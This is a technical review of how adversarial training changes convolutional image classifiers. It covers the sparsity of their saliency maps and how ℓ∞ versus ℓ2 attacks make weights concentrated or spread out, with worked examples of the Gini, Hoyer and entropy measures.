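# Adversarial training, diffuse features and interpretability in convolutional networks

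## Adversarial training, saliency maps and what a diffuse representation is

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Before each update, an algorithm alters the training images, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as it can, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. This makes the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it also changes what the network represents and where. One claim is that the network comes to spread its features over many units, which would make it harder to interpret. The evidence is divided, but some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because researchers have looked for spread in several different places, and a network can be spread out in one and concentrated in another.

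Most of this research concerns convolutional networks. Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 numbers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds the products and usually sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid, called a channel, shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Later layers run their own filters over the channels before them, so their patterns can take in more of the image. Near the end, a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives input from everything in the previous layer, helps turn the result into a score for each class.

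A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge at some angle, fur or a wheel. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports single units that match the concept of a tree, in networks trained only to classify or generate pictures of scenes. But training does not require features to match single units. A feature can also correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many units' activations, and then no single unit shows it cleanly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues leaned towards this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), suggesting that the whole space of activations holds most of the semantic information.

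### Adversarial examples and how to train against them

Szegedy and colleagues also named adversarial examples in the same paper. They found that they could change a network's prediction arbitrarily by adding a perturbation too small to see, and that the perturbed images also tended to fool networks with different settings or training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the linear behaviour of networks. In a purely linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Changing every pixel by a tiny ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm, which is the dual norm for this kind of attack). Over thousands of pixels, the total can be large even though no pixel changes visibly. According to a later account, standard networks also rely on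 non-robust features, which predict the label on clean images but can be reversed by a perturbation within the allowed size.

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained a network on such images. The formulation that later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

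$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S the set of perturbations δ the attacker can use. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation trains the network by searching for weights that keep the average loss over the data D low under that attack. If S contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to standard training.

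The attack norm determines the shape of the set S, and the perturbation budget ε determines its size. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any one value. The typical choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one value by 0.5 or all 3,072 values by about 0.009. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them by 8/255, or about 0.031, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. The two kinds of budget therefore can't be compared directly as numbers, and a statement about "robust networks" needs to specify the norm.

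Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss, in spite of its name. With an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
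4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights using the loss on the final image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose one colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The random start puts it at 103. Three upward steps take it to 109, and the projection sets it back to the limit of 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε.

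For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. For MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a big perturbation, but the digits are nearly black and white. Whether PGD finds anything close to the worst perturbation has to be tested empirically. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses lay close together with no outliers. This is decent evidence, at least for attacks that follow gradients. The update in step 5 also rests on experience more than proof. Danskin's theorem justifies it for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Training a deep network meets neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

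Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with standard training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. These 2017 figures are out of date, but two observations from the same experiments still matter when comparing robust with standard networks. First, training against a one-step attack failed when the allowed perturbations were large, because the network overfitted to that attack and PGD still broke it. Second, capacity mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn the task with standard training predicted the same class for every image under PGD training, so a robust network has a harder task than a standard network of the same size.

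### Three kinds of saliency map

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. The plain gradient map is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the logarithm of the class probability as the score, so their map shows how fast that logarithm changes as each pixel changes. Gradient maps often look noisy, with highlights on seemingly random pixels.

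SmoothGrad reduces the noise in a gradient map by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Zhang and Zhu averaged over 100 copies, with a noise level of one tenth of the range of pixel values. The smoother map describes the network's average behaviour around the image, which differs slightly from its behaviour at the image itself.

Integrated gradients, the main method of Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, begins at a baseline image u, for instance an all-black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image x. It adds up the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that each pixel has travelled:

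$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,u) = (x_i-u_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(u+a(x-u)\big)\,da$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the network's output F on the image and its output on the baseline. Because of the factor in front, a black pixel gets zero when the baseline is black, however sensitive the network is to it, so a mostly black image yields a fairly sparse map from any network. Chalasani and colleagues noted that MNIST attributions can look sparse even without adversarial training, since most of each image is black. They therefore compared the gain in sparseness over a standard network instead of raw sparseness.

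### Sparse in what, diffuse in what

Sparse means concentrated in a few components, and diffuse means spread over many. Both terms are ambiguous until the components are specified, and a convolutional network has at least four candidates. A saliency map can highlight a few pixels or the whole image. The filter weights can be mostly near zero or all of moderate size. A decision can depend on a few units or slightly on each of several hundred. Each neuron can represent one feature or contribute to representing many.

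Hoyer faced the same ambiguity earlier, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. His method describes each item of data as a mixture of building blocks, and either the blocks or the mixing coefficients can be sparse, so he had to ask "what exactly should be sparse?" His example is a doctor looking for patterns of disease. Most diseases are rare, so each patient has few of them and the coefficients are sparse. But one disease can cause a great many symptoms, so the blocks are not sparse. Hoyer also tested the method on photographs of faces. When he required sparse blocks, he got local parts of faces. When he required sparse coefficients instead and left the blocks free, each block became an image of a whole face.

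The same is true of networks small enough to write down. Suppose a network has four input pixels and a linear output. If four units each read only pixel 1 and the output averages them, the saliency map is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is as sparse as possible, but the decision depends equally on four units. If a single unit reads all four pixels equally, the map is diffuse, but the decision depends on one unit. Saliency can also be sparse when the weights are not. Two units with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) have no zero weights, yet their sum responds only to pixel 1. Chalasani and colleagues similarly concluded that in real deep networks, the sparse attributions that came with adversarial training did not necessarily reflect sparse weights.

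A sparser saliency map by itself is therefore no evidence of how many units a robust network uses or how many features share a neuron.

### Gini, Hoyer and the effective number

All the measures below take a list of N magnitudes (absolute values, where the originals have signs) and return one number. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the values sorted from smallest to largest, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define it as

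$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

For (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) the sum is 1.2, so the sorted shares are 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.75. The formula weights them by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which gives a total of 0.25, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50.

Hoyer's measure compares the sum of the values with their Euclidean length:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N}-\sum_j c_j\big/\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

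Here the length is √0.84, or 0.917, the ratio is 1.31, and the measure is (2 − 1.31)/(2 − 1) = 0.69.

The effective number runs in the opposite direction, so a larger value means a more diffuse list. It is exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy and p is each component's share of the total. In the example, H is 0.837 and exp(H) is 2.3, so the list is about as spread out as 2.3 equal components would be.

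| Values | Gini | Hoyer | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) with 0.1 added to each | 0.38 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) written out twice | 0.50 | 0.53 | 4.6 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) plus four zeros | 0.75 | 0.83 | 2.3 |

The Gini index of (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.75 because the maximum for N values is 1 − 1/N. For a map of 3,072 values the maximum is 0.9997, so the shortfall from 1 matters only for short lists. The fourth row is relevant to saliency maps because a faint, even background across the whole image lowers both indices, although the same pixel still dominates. A method that only removes noise will therefore make a map score as sparser.

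The last two rows show what happens when networks differ in width. Duplicating every component does not change the Gini index, but it lowers Hoyer's measure and doubles the effective number. Adding dead components raises both the Gini index and Hoyer's measure but does not change the effective number. Hurley and Rickard turned intuitions of this kind into six criteria and tested fifteen measures against them. Only the Gini index satisfied all six, and Hoyer's measure failed only the one about duplication. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists a newer measure, the PQ Index, that also meets all six. Either the Gini index or Hoyer's measure is suitable for comparing two networks of identical architecture.

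### Superposition and polysemantic units

Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). For example, a layer of two neurons can represent five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with activation 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. If features are rarely active at the same time, the network can suppress this interference with a threshold and keep all five. Rarely active features therefore encourage neurons that each respond to several features.

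Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the effective number to estimate the crowding. They break a layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation pattern as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then compute exp(H) over the features' shares of total activation and divide by the number of neurons. A result above 1 means superposition. This ratio measures features per neuron, so finding how many neurons each feature occupies requires a separate measurement.

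A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets. As Bereska and colleagues point out, superposition inevitably produces such units, but they can also arise without it. For example, two neurons can represent two features without any overlap, but if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as the driver of adversarial vulnerability, but the results of Bereska and colleagues contradict the simple version of that idea.

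Whether spreading features across units makes a network harder to interpret depends partly on the method used. Inspecting units one at a time is easier when each unit represents one thing, so adversarial training would make it harder if it spread features out. It might cause much less difficulty for people who look for directions in the whole activation space, where Szegedy and colleagues thought most of the meaning lay, because a feature spread over fifty units could still be clear to them.

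## How concentrated the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks have sparser saliency maps than standard networks. Two research groups found this using different sparsity indices and different kinds of saliency map. Where they give numbers, the increases in sparsity are modest, and they don't seem to extend to networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. The claim predates these measurements and was first based on visual inspection of the maps.

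### What the first maps looked like

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel for standard and robust networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) with a few broad animal classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other things people would notice in the image, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. They clipped and rescaled the gradients for display but did not smooth them. Until then, researchers had needed more elaborate techniques to extract anything recognisable from a standard network's gradients.

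Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient much further than the training budget allowed. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.314 in training and 4.7 in this test. Following the robust networks' gradients often made a photograph look like a member of another class, whereas following the standard networks' gradients produced a noisy copy of the original. They attributed the difference to invariance. Adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny changes to pixels, as people do, so its features should end up closer to human ones. They described their gradient experiments as "only exploratory" and didn't measure sparsity.

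Zhang and Zhu made the claim about sparsity a year later. They trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets. Nine were robust networks, trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or one-step attacks of various strengths. The other two, a standard network and a deliberately underfitted one, were trained on clean images. The underfitted network was about as inaccurate on clean images as some of the robust networks, which helps rule out lower accuracy alone as the explanation for a difference between robust and standard networks. Comparing SmoothGrad maps by eye, Zhang and Zhu found the robust networks' maps "much more sparse" and concentrated on the contours of objects. They reached the same conclusion from plain gradient maps, although those were noisier, especially for the standard and underfitted networks.

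However, people are poor judges of sparsity by eye, because the arrangement of bright pixels affects their impression as well as the concentration. Bright pixels along a dog's outline look tidier than the same pixels scattered at random, but the Gini index and Hoyer's measure are identical for both maps because they ignore pixel position. The apparent sparsity of the maps in 2019 could therefore have been partly due to how their pixels were arranged.

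Whether adversarial training produced cleaner saliency maps also depended on the kind of attack. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against an attack that distorts the image's geometry instead of adding a bounded perturbation to its pixel values. This network was about as vulnerable to PGD as a standard network. The distances between its saliency maps were also close to those of a standard network and much larger than those of a PGD-trained one.

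### Do robust networks use the shapes in their maps?

A map full of contours suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network uses contours. Zhang and Zhu tested this separately by altering the test images in ways that destroy either texture or shape. They hadn't trained the networks on images altered in these ways. For each network, they took the test images it had classified correctly and measured how many it still got right after the alteration.

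To destroy texture, they first used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting but keeps its large-scale layout. They also used saturation, which pushes every pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards black or white:

$$v' = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac12$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. A slightly light pixel with v = 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1024, where the image is almost purely black and white. Fine shading disappears, but outlines remain. To destroy shape, the patches in a grid cut from the image were shuffled, which leaves the texture inside each patch intact.

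These are some of their results on Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 257 categories. Every figure except the clean accuracy is the percentage of previously correct images that stayed correct.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Saturated (p = 1024) | Shuffled (4 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 23.1 | 33.4 |
| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
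| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 51.9 | 20.1 |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 8 | 69.8 | 21.6 | 49.3 | 22.2 |

The clearest result is for saturation, where robust networks kept far more of their accuracy than standard ones. They kept more when trained with a larger budget, and underfitting made almost no difference. On stylised images the gain was only a few points, and networks trained with the smaller ℓ∞ budget did slightly better than those trained with the larger one. This gain was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, where the score rose from 7.3% for the standard network to 18.8% for the one trained with a budget of 8/255.

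In the shuffling test, the standard network fell to 51.5%, the underfitted network to 33.4% and the most robust ℓ∞ network to 20.1%. More than half of the gap between the standard and robust networks could therefore come from a poorer fit to the data rather than a greater reliance on shape.

Zhang and Zhu also filtered the images by spatial frequency. When they kept only the low frequencies, which carry the coarse variation in brightness, a standard network classified 15.8% of the images correctly and an ℓ∞-trained one 71.1%. With only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%. They took this as further evidence that robust networks rely on shape, since contours depend more on low frequencies than textures do. The results are also compatible with the weaker claim that robust networks use coarse structure of any kind. Both the saliency maps and these accuracies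 are evidence that fine detail matters less to a robust network than to a standard one.

### Alignment between the map and the image

The first attempt to put a number on the visual impression measured resemblance and not sparsity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the alignment of a map with its image as

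$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

Here Ψ is the score of the predicted class, its gradient is the saliency map, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and the map. Dividing by the map's Euclidean length makes the result independent of the gradient's size. For a given image, alignment is highest when the map is proportional to the image.

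They compared this alignment with the network's robustness at the image, which is the Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the score is ⟨x, w⟩ and the gradient is the weight vector w. The distance to the decision boundary is |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖, which equals the alignment. Such a classifier can therefore become more robust at an image only if its saliency map resembles that image more.

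The connection between robustness and alignment is weaker in deep networks because they are nonlinear and have constant terms (biases). Etmann and colleagues showed that a network's robustness, estimated from its gradients, cannot exceed the alignment plus two error terms. One depends on the biases, and the other on how much the gradient for the predicted class differs from the gradient of that class's lead over its closest rival. A very robust network must therefore have well-aligned maps if both terms are small, but not necessarily if they are large.

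To test this, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. They made the networks more robust by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss, rather than by adversarial training, and varied the strength of this penalty. They then attacked 1,000 images per network to find the distance from each image to the nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. This suggests that the clearer maps come with robustness itself, whichever of the two methods produces it.

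But a well-aligned map can be completely diffuse. For an evenly grey image of four pixels, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the map (1, 1, 1, 1) is as diffuse as possible and has an alignment of 1, the maximum for this image. The map (1, 0, 0, 0) is as sparse as possible and has an alignment of only 0.5. If these maps are the gradients of two linear classifiers, the image is also twice as far in Euclidean distance from the decision boundary of the classifier with the diffuse map. Etmann and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that robust networks' maps resemble the image, but they do not show whether the maps are sparse.

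Alignment is an imperfect measure of interpretability too, as they pointed out. Its value depends on how the image is encoded, such as the colour space and whether black is 0. In an MNIST image, black pixels are 0 and add nothing to the product of image and map, so a map that correctly marks the absence of a stroke as important does not score higher for it.

### Gini indices on three image datasets

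Chalasani and colleagues were the first of the two groups to measure sparsity directly. They calculated the Gini index of maps from integrated gradients and from DeepSHAP, which passes credit for the output back through the layers by comparing each activation with its value on reference images. Their networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes and shoes in the same format as MNIST) had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10, they used the same wide residual network design that Mądry and colleagues had used.

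They compared each robust network with a standard network and with one trained on clean images with an ℓ1 penalty. This penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. If sparse weights were enough to make saliency maps sparse, the penalty should have made the maps about as sparse as adversarial training did.

The table shows the average increase in the Gini index over the standard network and, in brackets, the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

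| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Map | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Integrated gradients | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | DeepSHAP | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.007 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Integrated gradients | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | DeepSHAP | 0.08 (4.7) | 0.003 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Integrated gradients | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |

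In every row, the gain from adversarial training was about 4 to 27 times the gain from the penalty. The penalty did nearly as well only on two tabular datasets, where the model was a logistic regression. On a dataset of spam emails, adversarial training gained 0.17 and the penalty gained 0.15. In a one-layer model, unlike a deep one, zero weights lead directly to zero attributions.

A gain of 0.08 is about what you would get by blanking a random fifth of the pixels in a standard network's map with a Gini index of 0.60 and leaving the rest unchanged. That is a real difference, but the map would still have far more than a handful of bright pixels. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was small, an eighth of the usual 8/255, so this row shows the effect of mild adversarial training, which also reduced accuracy only slightly.

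Making saliency maps sparser through adversarial training can reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the robust network lost 4.7 points. Chalasani and colleagues varied the strength of both methods and plotted accuracy against the Gini index, and adversarial training gave the better trade-off on the image datasets. Kim, Seo and Jeon had also reported a trade-off in *Bridging adversarial robustness and gradient interpretability* (2019). In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) credit them, along with Tsipras and colleagues, with early observations that robust networks have maps that match what people perceive but lower accuracy on clean images.

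### Smaller gradients and sparser gradients

Lunk and colleagues measured the plain gradient, which doesn't depend on a baseline image or averaging. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18 networks with a range of ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each budget. For ImageNet, they used ResNet50 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained and released in 2020. On both datasets, they recorded the gradient's ℓ1 norm, thresholded sparsity and Hoyer sparsity.

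As expected, adversarial training lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which limits the effect of a small ℓ∞ perturbation. It also raised thresholded sparsity, the share of gradient components with magnitude below a fixed level. Even small budgets lowered the norm considerably and raised the sparsity, while leaving accuracy about the same as with standard training. The five seeds gave almost identical results, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the pattern on CIFAR-10.

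Thresholded sparsity has a serious flaw for this comparison, however, because shrinking any gradient makes it look sparser. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, the gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a sparsity of 0 because no component lies below the threshold. Multiplying every component by 0.4 doesn't change the relative importance of the pixels, but the gradient becomes (0.36, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), and its sparsity rises to 75% because three of the four components are now below the threshold.

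Thresholded sparsity, the share of a saliency map's components that fall below a fixed threshold, can rise without any change in how a network classifies images. Dividing all of a network's class scores by ten leaves every classification the same but makes the gradients of those scores ten times smaller, so more of their components fall below the threshold. Adversarial training also makes gradients smaller, so it would raise thresholded sparsity even if the maps stayed just as diffuse.

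Hoyer's measure avoids the problem, because multiplying the gradient by 0.4 shrinks its ℓ1 norm and its Euclidean length by the same factor, so the measure stays at 0.69 in the example. The Gini index doesn't depend on scale either, so the objection doesn't apply to Chalasani and colleagues' figures. Lunk and colleagues found that Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet50 on ImageNet. This is the strongest evidence that ℓ∞ training makes plain gradient maps sparser, not just fainter.

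They give exact Hoyer values for a simpler case, a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons that distinguishes frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The average was about 0.12 with standard training, 0.20 with adversarial training, and 0.22 with a closely related method that penalises how much the output can vary within the budget.

For comparison, a list of 3,072 random numbers drawn from a bell curve has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. The standard network's gradients were therefore more evenly spread than pure noise, and adversarial training made them about as sparse as noise. These networks are fully connected, and deep convolutional ones may have higher values, but the example shows that one map can be sparser than another without being sparse in the everyday sense. Lunk and colleagues make a similar point about a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, in which very few gradient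 components were exactly zero, although most were extremely close to it.

### Training against ℓ2 attacks

Lunk and colleagues ran two further experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to find out what causes the effect. In one, they trained only on clean images and varied the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Weight decay did not make the networks robust, and Hoyer sparsity hardly changed. The result was the same for the network with one hidden layer, which had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 both with and without weight decay.

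In the other experiment, they kept the weight decay fixed and trained against ℓ2 attacks. This affected the networks' robustness, their clean accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but did not significantly change Hoyer sparsity. Sparsity fell as the attack budget grew, so the maps became, if anything, slightly more diffuse.

That result comes from one architecture on one dataset, and the decrease was small. Still, it rules out the simple account that any kind of robustness makes gradients sparse. It also fits the paper's theory, which predicts sparse gradients for ℓ∞ but not ℓ2 attacks.

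In Zhang and Zhu's tests, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks performed almost exactly like ℓ∞-trained ones on saturated and shuffled images. Etmann and colleagues penalized the Euclidean length of the gradient, and their more robust networks also produced clearer maps. Networks can apparently come to rely on coarse structure and produce maps that look better to people without much change in how concentrated the maps are. This comparison is indirect because nobody in these studies measured both shape reliance and Hoyer sparsity on the same networks.

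### Sparse, convincing and faithful

A sparse saliency map concentrates on few pixels, a convincing one highlights what a person would have picked, and a faithful one correctly shows what the network responds to. Adversarial training can improve one of these properties without improving the others.

At large budgets, saliency maps seem to keep getting sparser but become less convincing. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, to compare gradients with the direction in which a small change would make an image more typical of natural images. On CIFAR-10, with three different ways of making networks robust, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Excessively robust networks on small ImageNet pictures lost both accuracy and similarity. Lunk and colleagues, by contrast,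 found that Hoyer sparsity kept rising with the ℓ∞ budget. The two studies used different networks and ranges of robustness, so this is only suggestive, but it would be unwise to choose a budget by sparsity alone.

A convincing saliency map isn't evidence that the network's decision is correct. Lunk and colleagues took a photograph of a hummingbird and computed the gradients for two wrong classes, goldfish and tennis ball. The standard network produced unstructured noise, while the robust networks produced sparser, more structured maps, even though the picture contained neither object. Someone shown only a robust network's goldfish map could easily take its structure as a sign that the network had found a goldfish.

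The plain gradient is as faithful a description of a standard network's sensitivity as it is of a robust network's. A standard network's map may be noisy simply because the network is sensitive to scattered pixels. Adversarial training produces a different network with different sensitivities, and although its map is easier to read, that map can't explain what a standard network does with the same image.

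The gradient is exact only for very small changes, though, and people usually want to know what matters over larger ones. Etmann and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest change of class from the scores and gradients at the original image alone, as if the network were linear, and compared the estimate with the distances that actual attacks found. On ImageNet the estimate was fairly realistic. For the networks they trained, then, the gradient was informative well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image, at least about the distance to the decision boundary. The test doesn't show whether each pixel's value in the map is equally trustworthy over that distance.

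The measured concentration also depends on the type of saliency map. Zhang and Zhu used plain gradients and SmoothGrad because only variants of the gradient and GradCAM had passed a systematic test of gradient-based methods by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). GradCAM produces a class activation map, which shows where in the image the channels of a late layer were active, weighted by their influence on the class score. The map's sparsity depends on how localised those channels are, so the Gini and Hoyer results for pixel-level maps don't necessarily apply to it.

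According to Lunk and colleagues, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi observed in *Training for trustworthy saliency maps* (2026) that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable on the output side. Roughly, this means that the explanation can shift even when the network's output has barely changed. That is a practical problem for someone using the map to justify a decision, since two nearly identical outputs could come with noticeably different reasons.

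## How the norm of the attack makes weights sparse or spread out

Training against ℓ∞ attacks made saliency maps sparser, but training against ℓ2 attacks did not. The likely reason is clearest in a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula and its effect depends on how the weights are distributed over the pixels. A similar formula applies to the input gradient of a deep network, but it is not directly related to how many hidden units the network uses.

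### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes gives an image x the score w·x + b, where w has one weight per pixel and b is a constant. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), so the worst perturbation within the budget leaves

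$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has size at most 1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for convex losses in general, including regression losses.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear models. An ℓ2 attacker can change any of the pixels, but the whole perturbation has a fixed Euclidean length ε. The best attack points opposite to w and lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w.

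Take ε = 0.1, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), y = +1 and b = 0:

| Weights | Clean margin | Cost of ℓ∞ attack | Cost of ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have the same clean margin. The ℓ∞ attack reduces both margins by the same amount, but the ℓ2 attack reduces the margin only half as much for the spread-out weights, so training against the ℓ2 attack favours spread-out weights.

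The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same ℓ2 norm, which makes comparing them relevant if weight decay keeps that norm down. The ℓ2 attack can change the output equally for both, but the ℓ∞ attack can change it twice as much for the spread-out weights. The gap widens with the number of pixels. Weights spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have an ℓ1 norm about 55 times their ℓ2 norm.

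However, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also has twice the clean margin, and its margin after the ℓ∞ attack is still larger, at 1.8 compared with 0.9. An ℓ∞ attack is a reason to concentrate the weights when some pixels are much less useful than others, but not when all pixels are equally useful.

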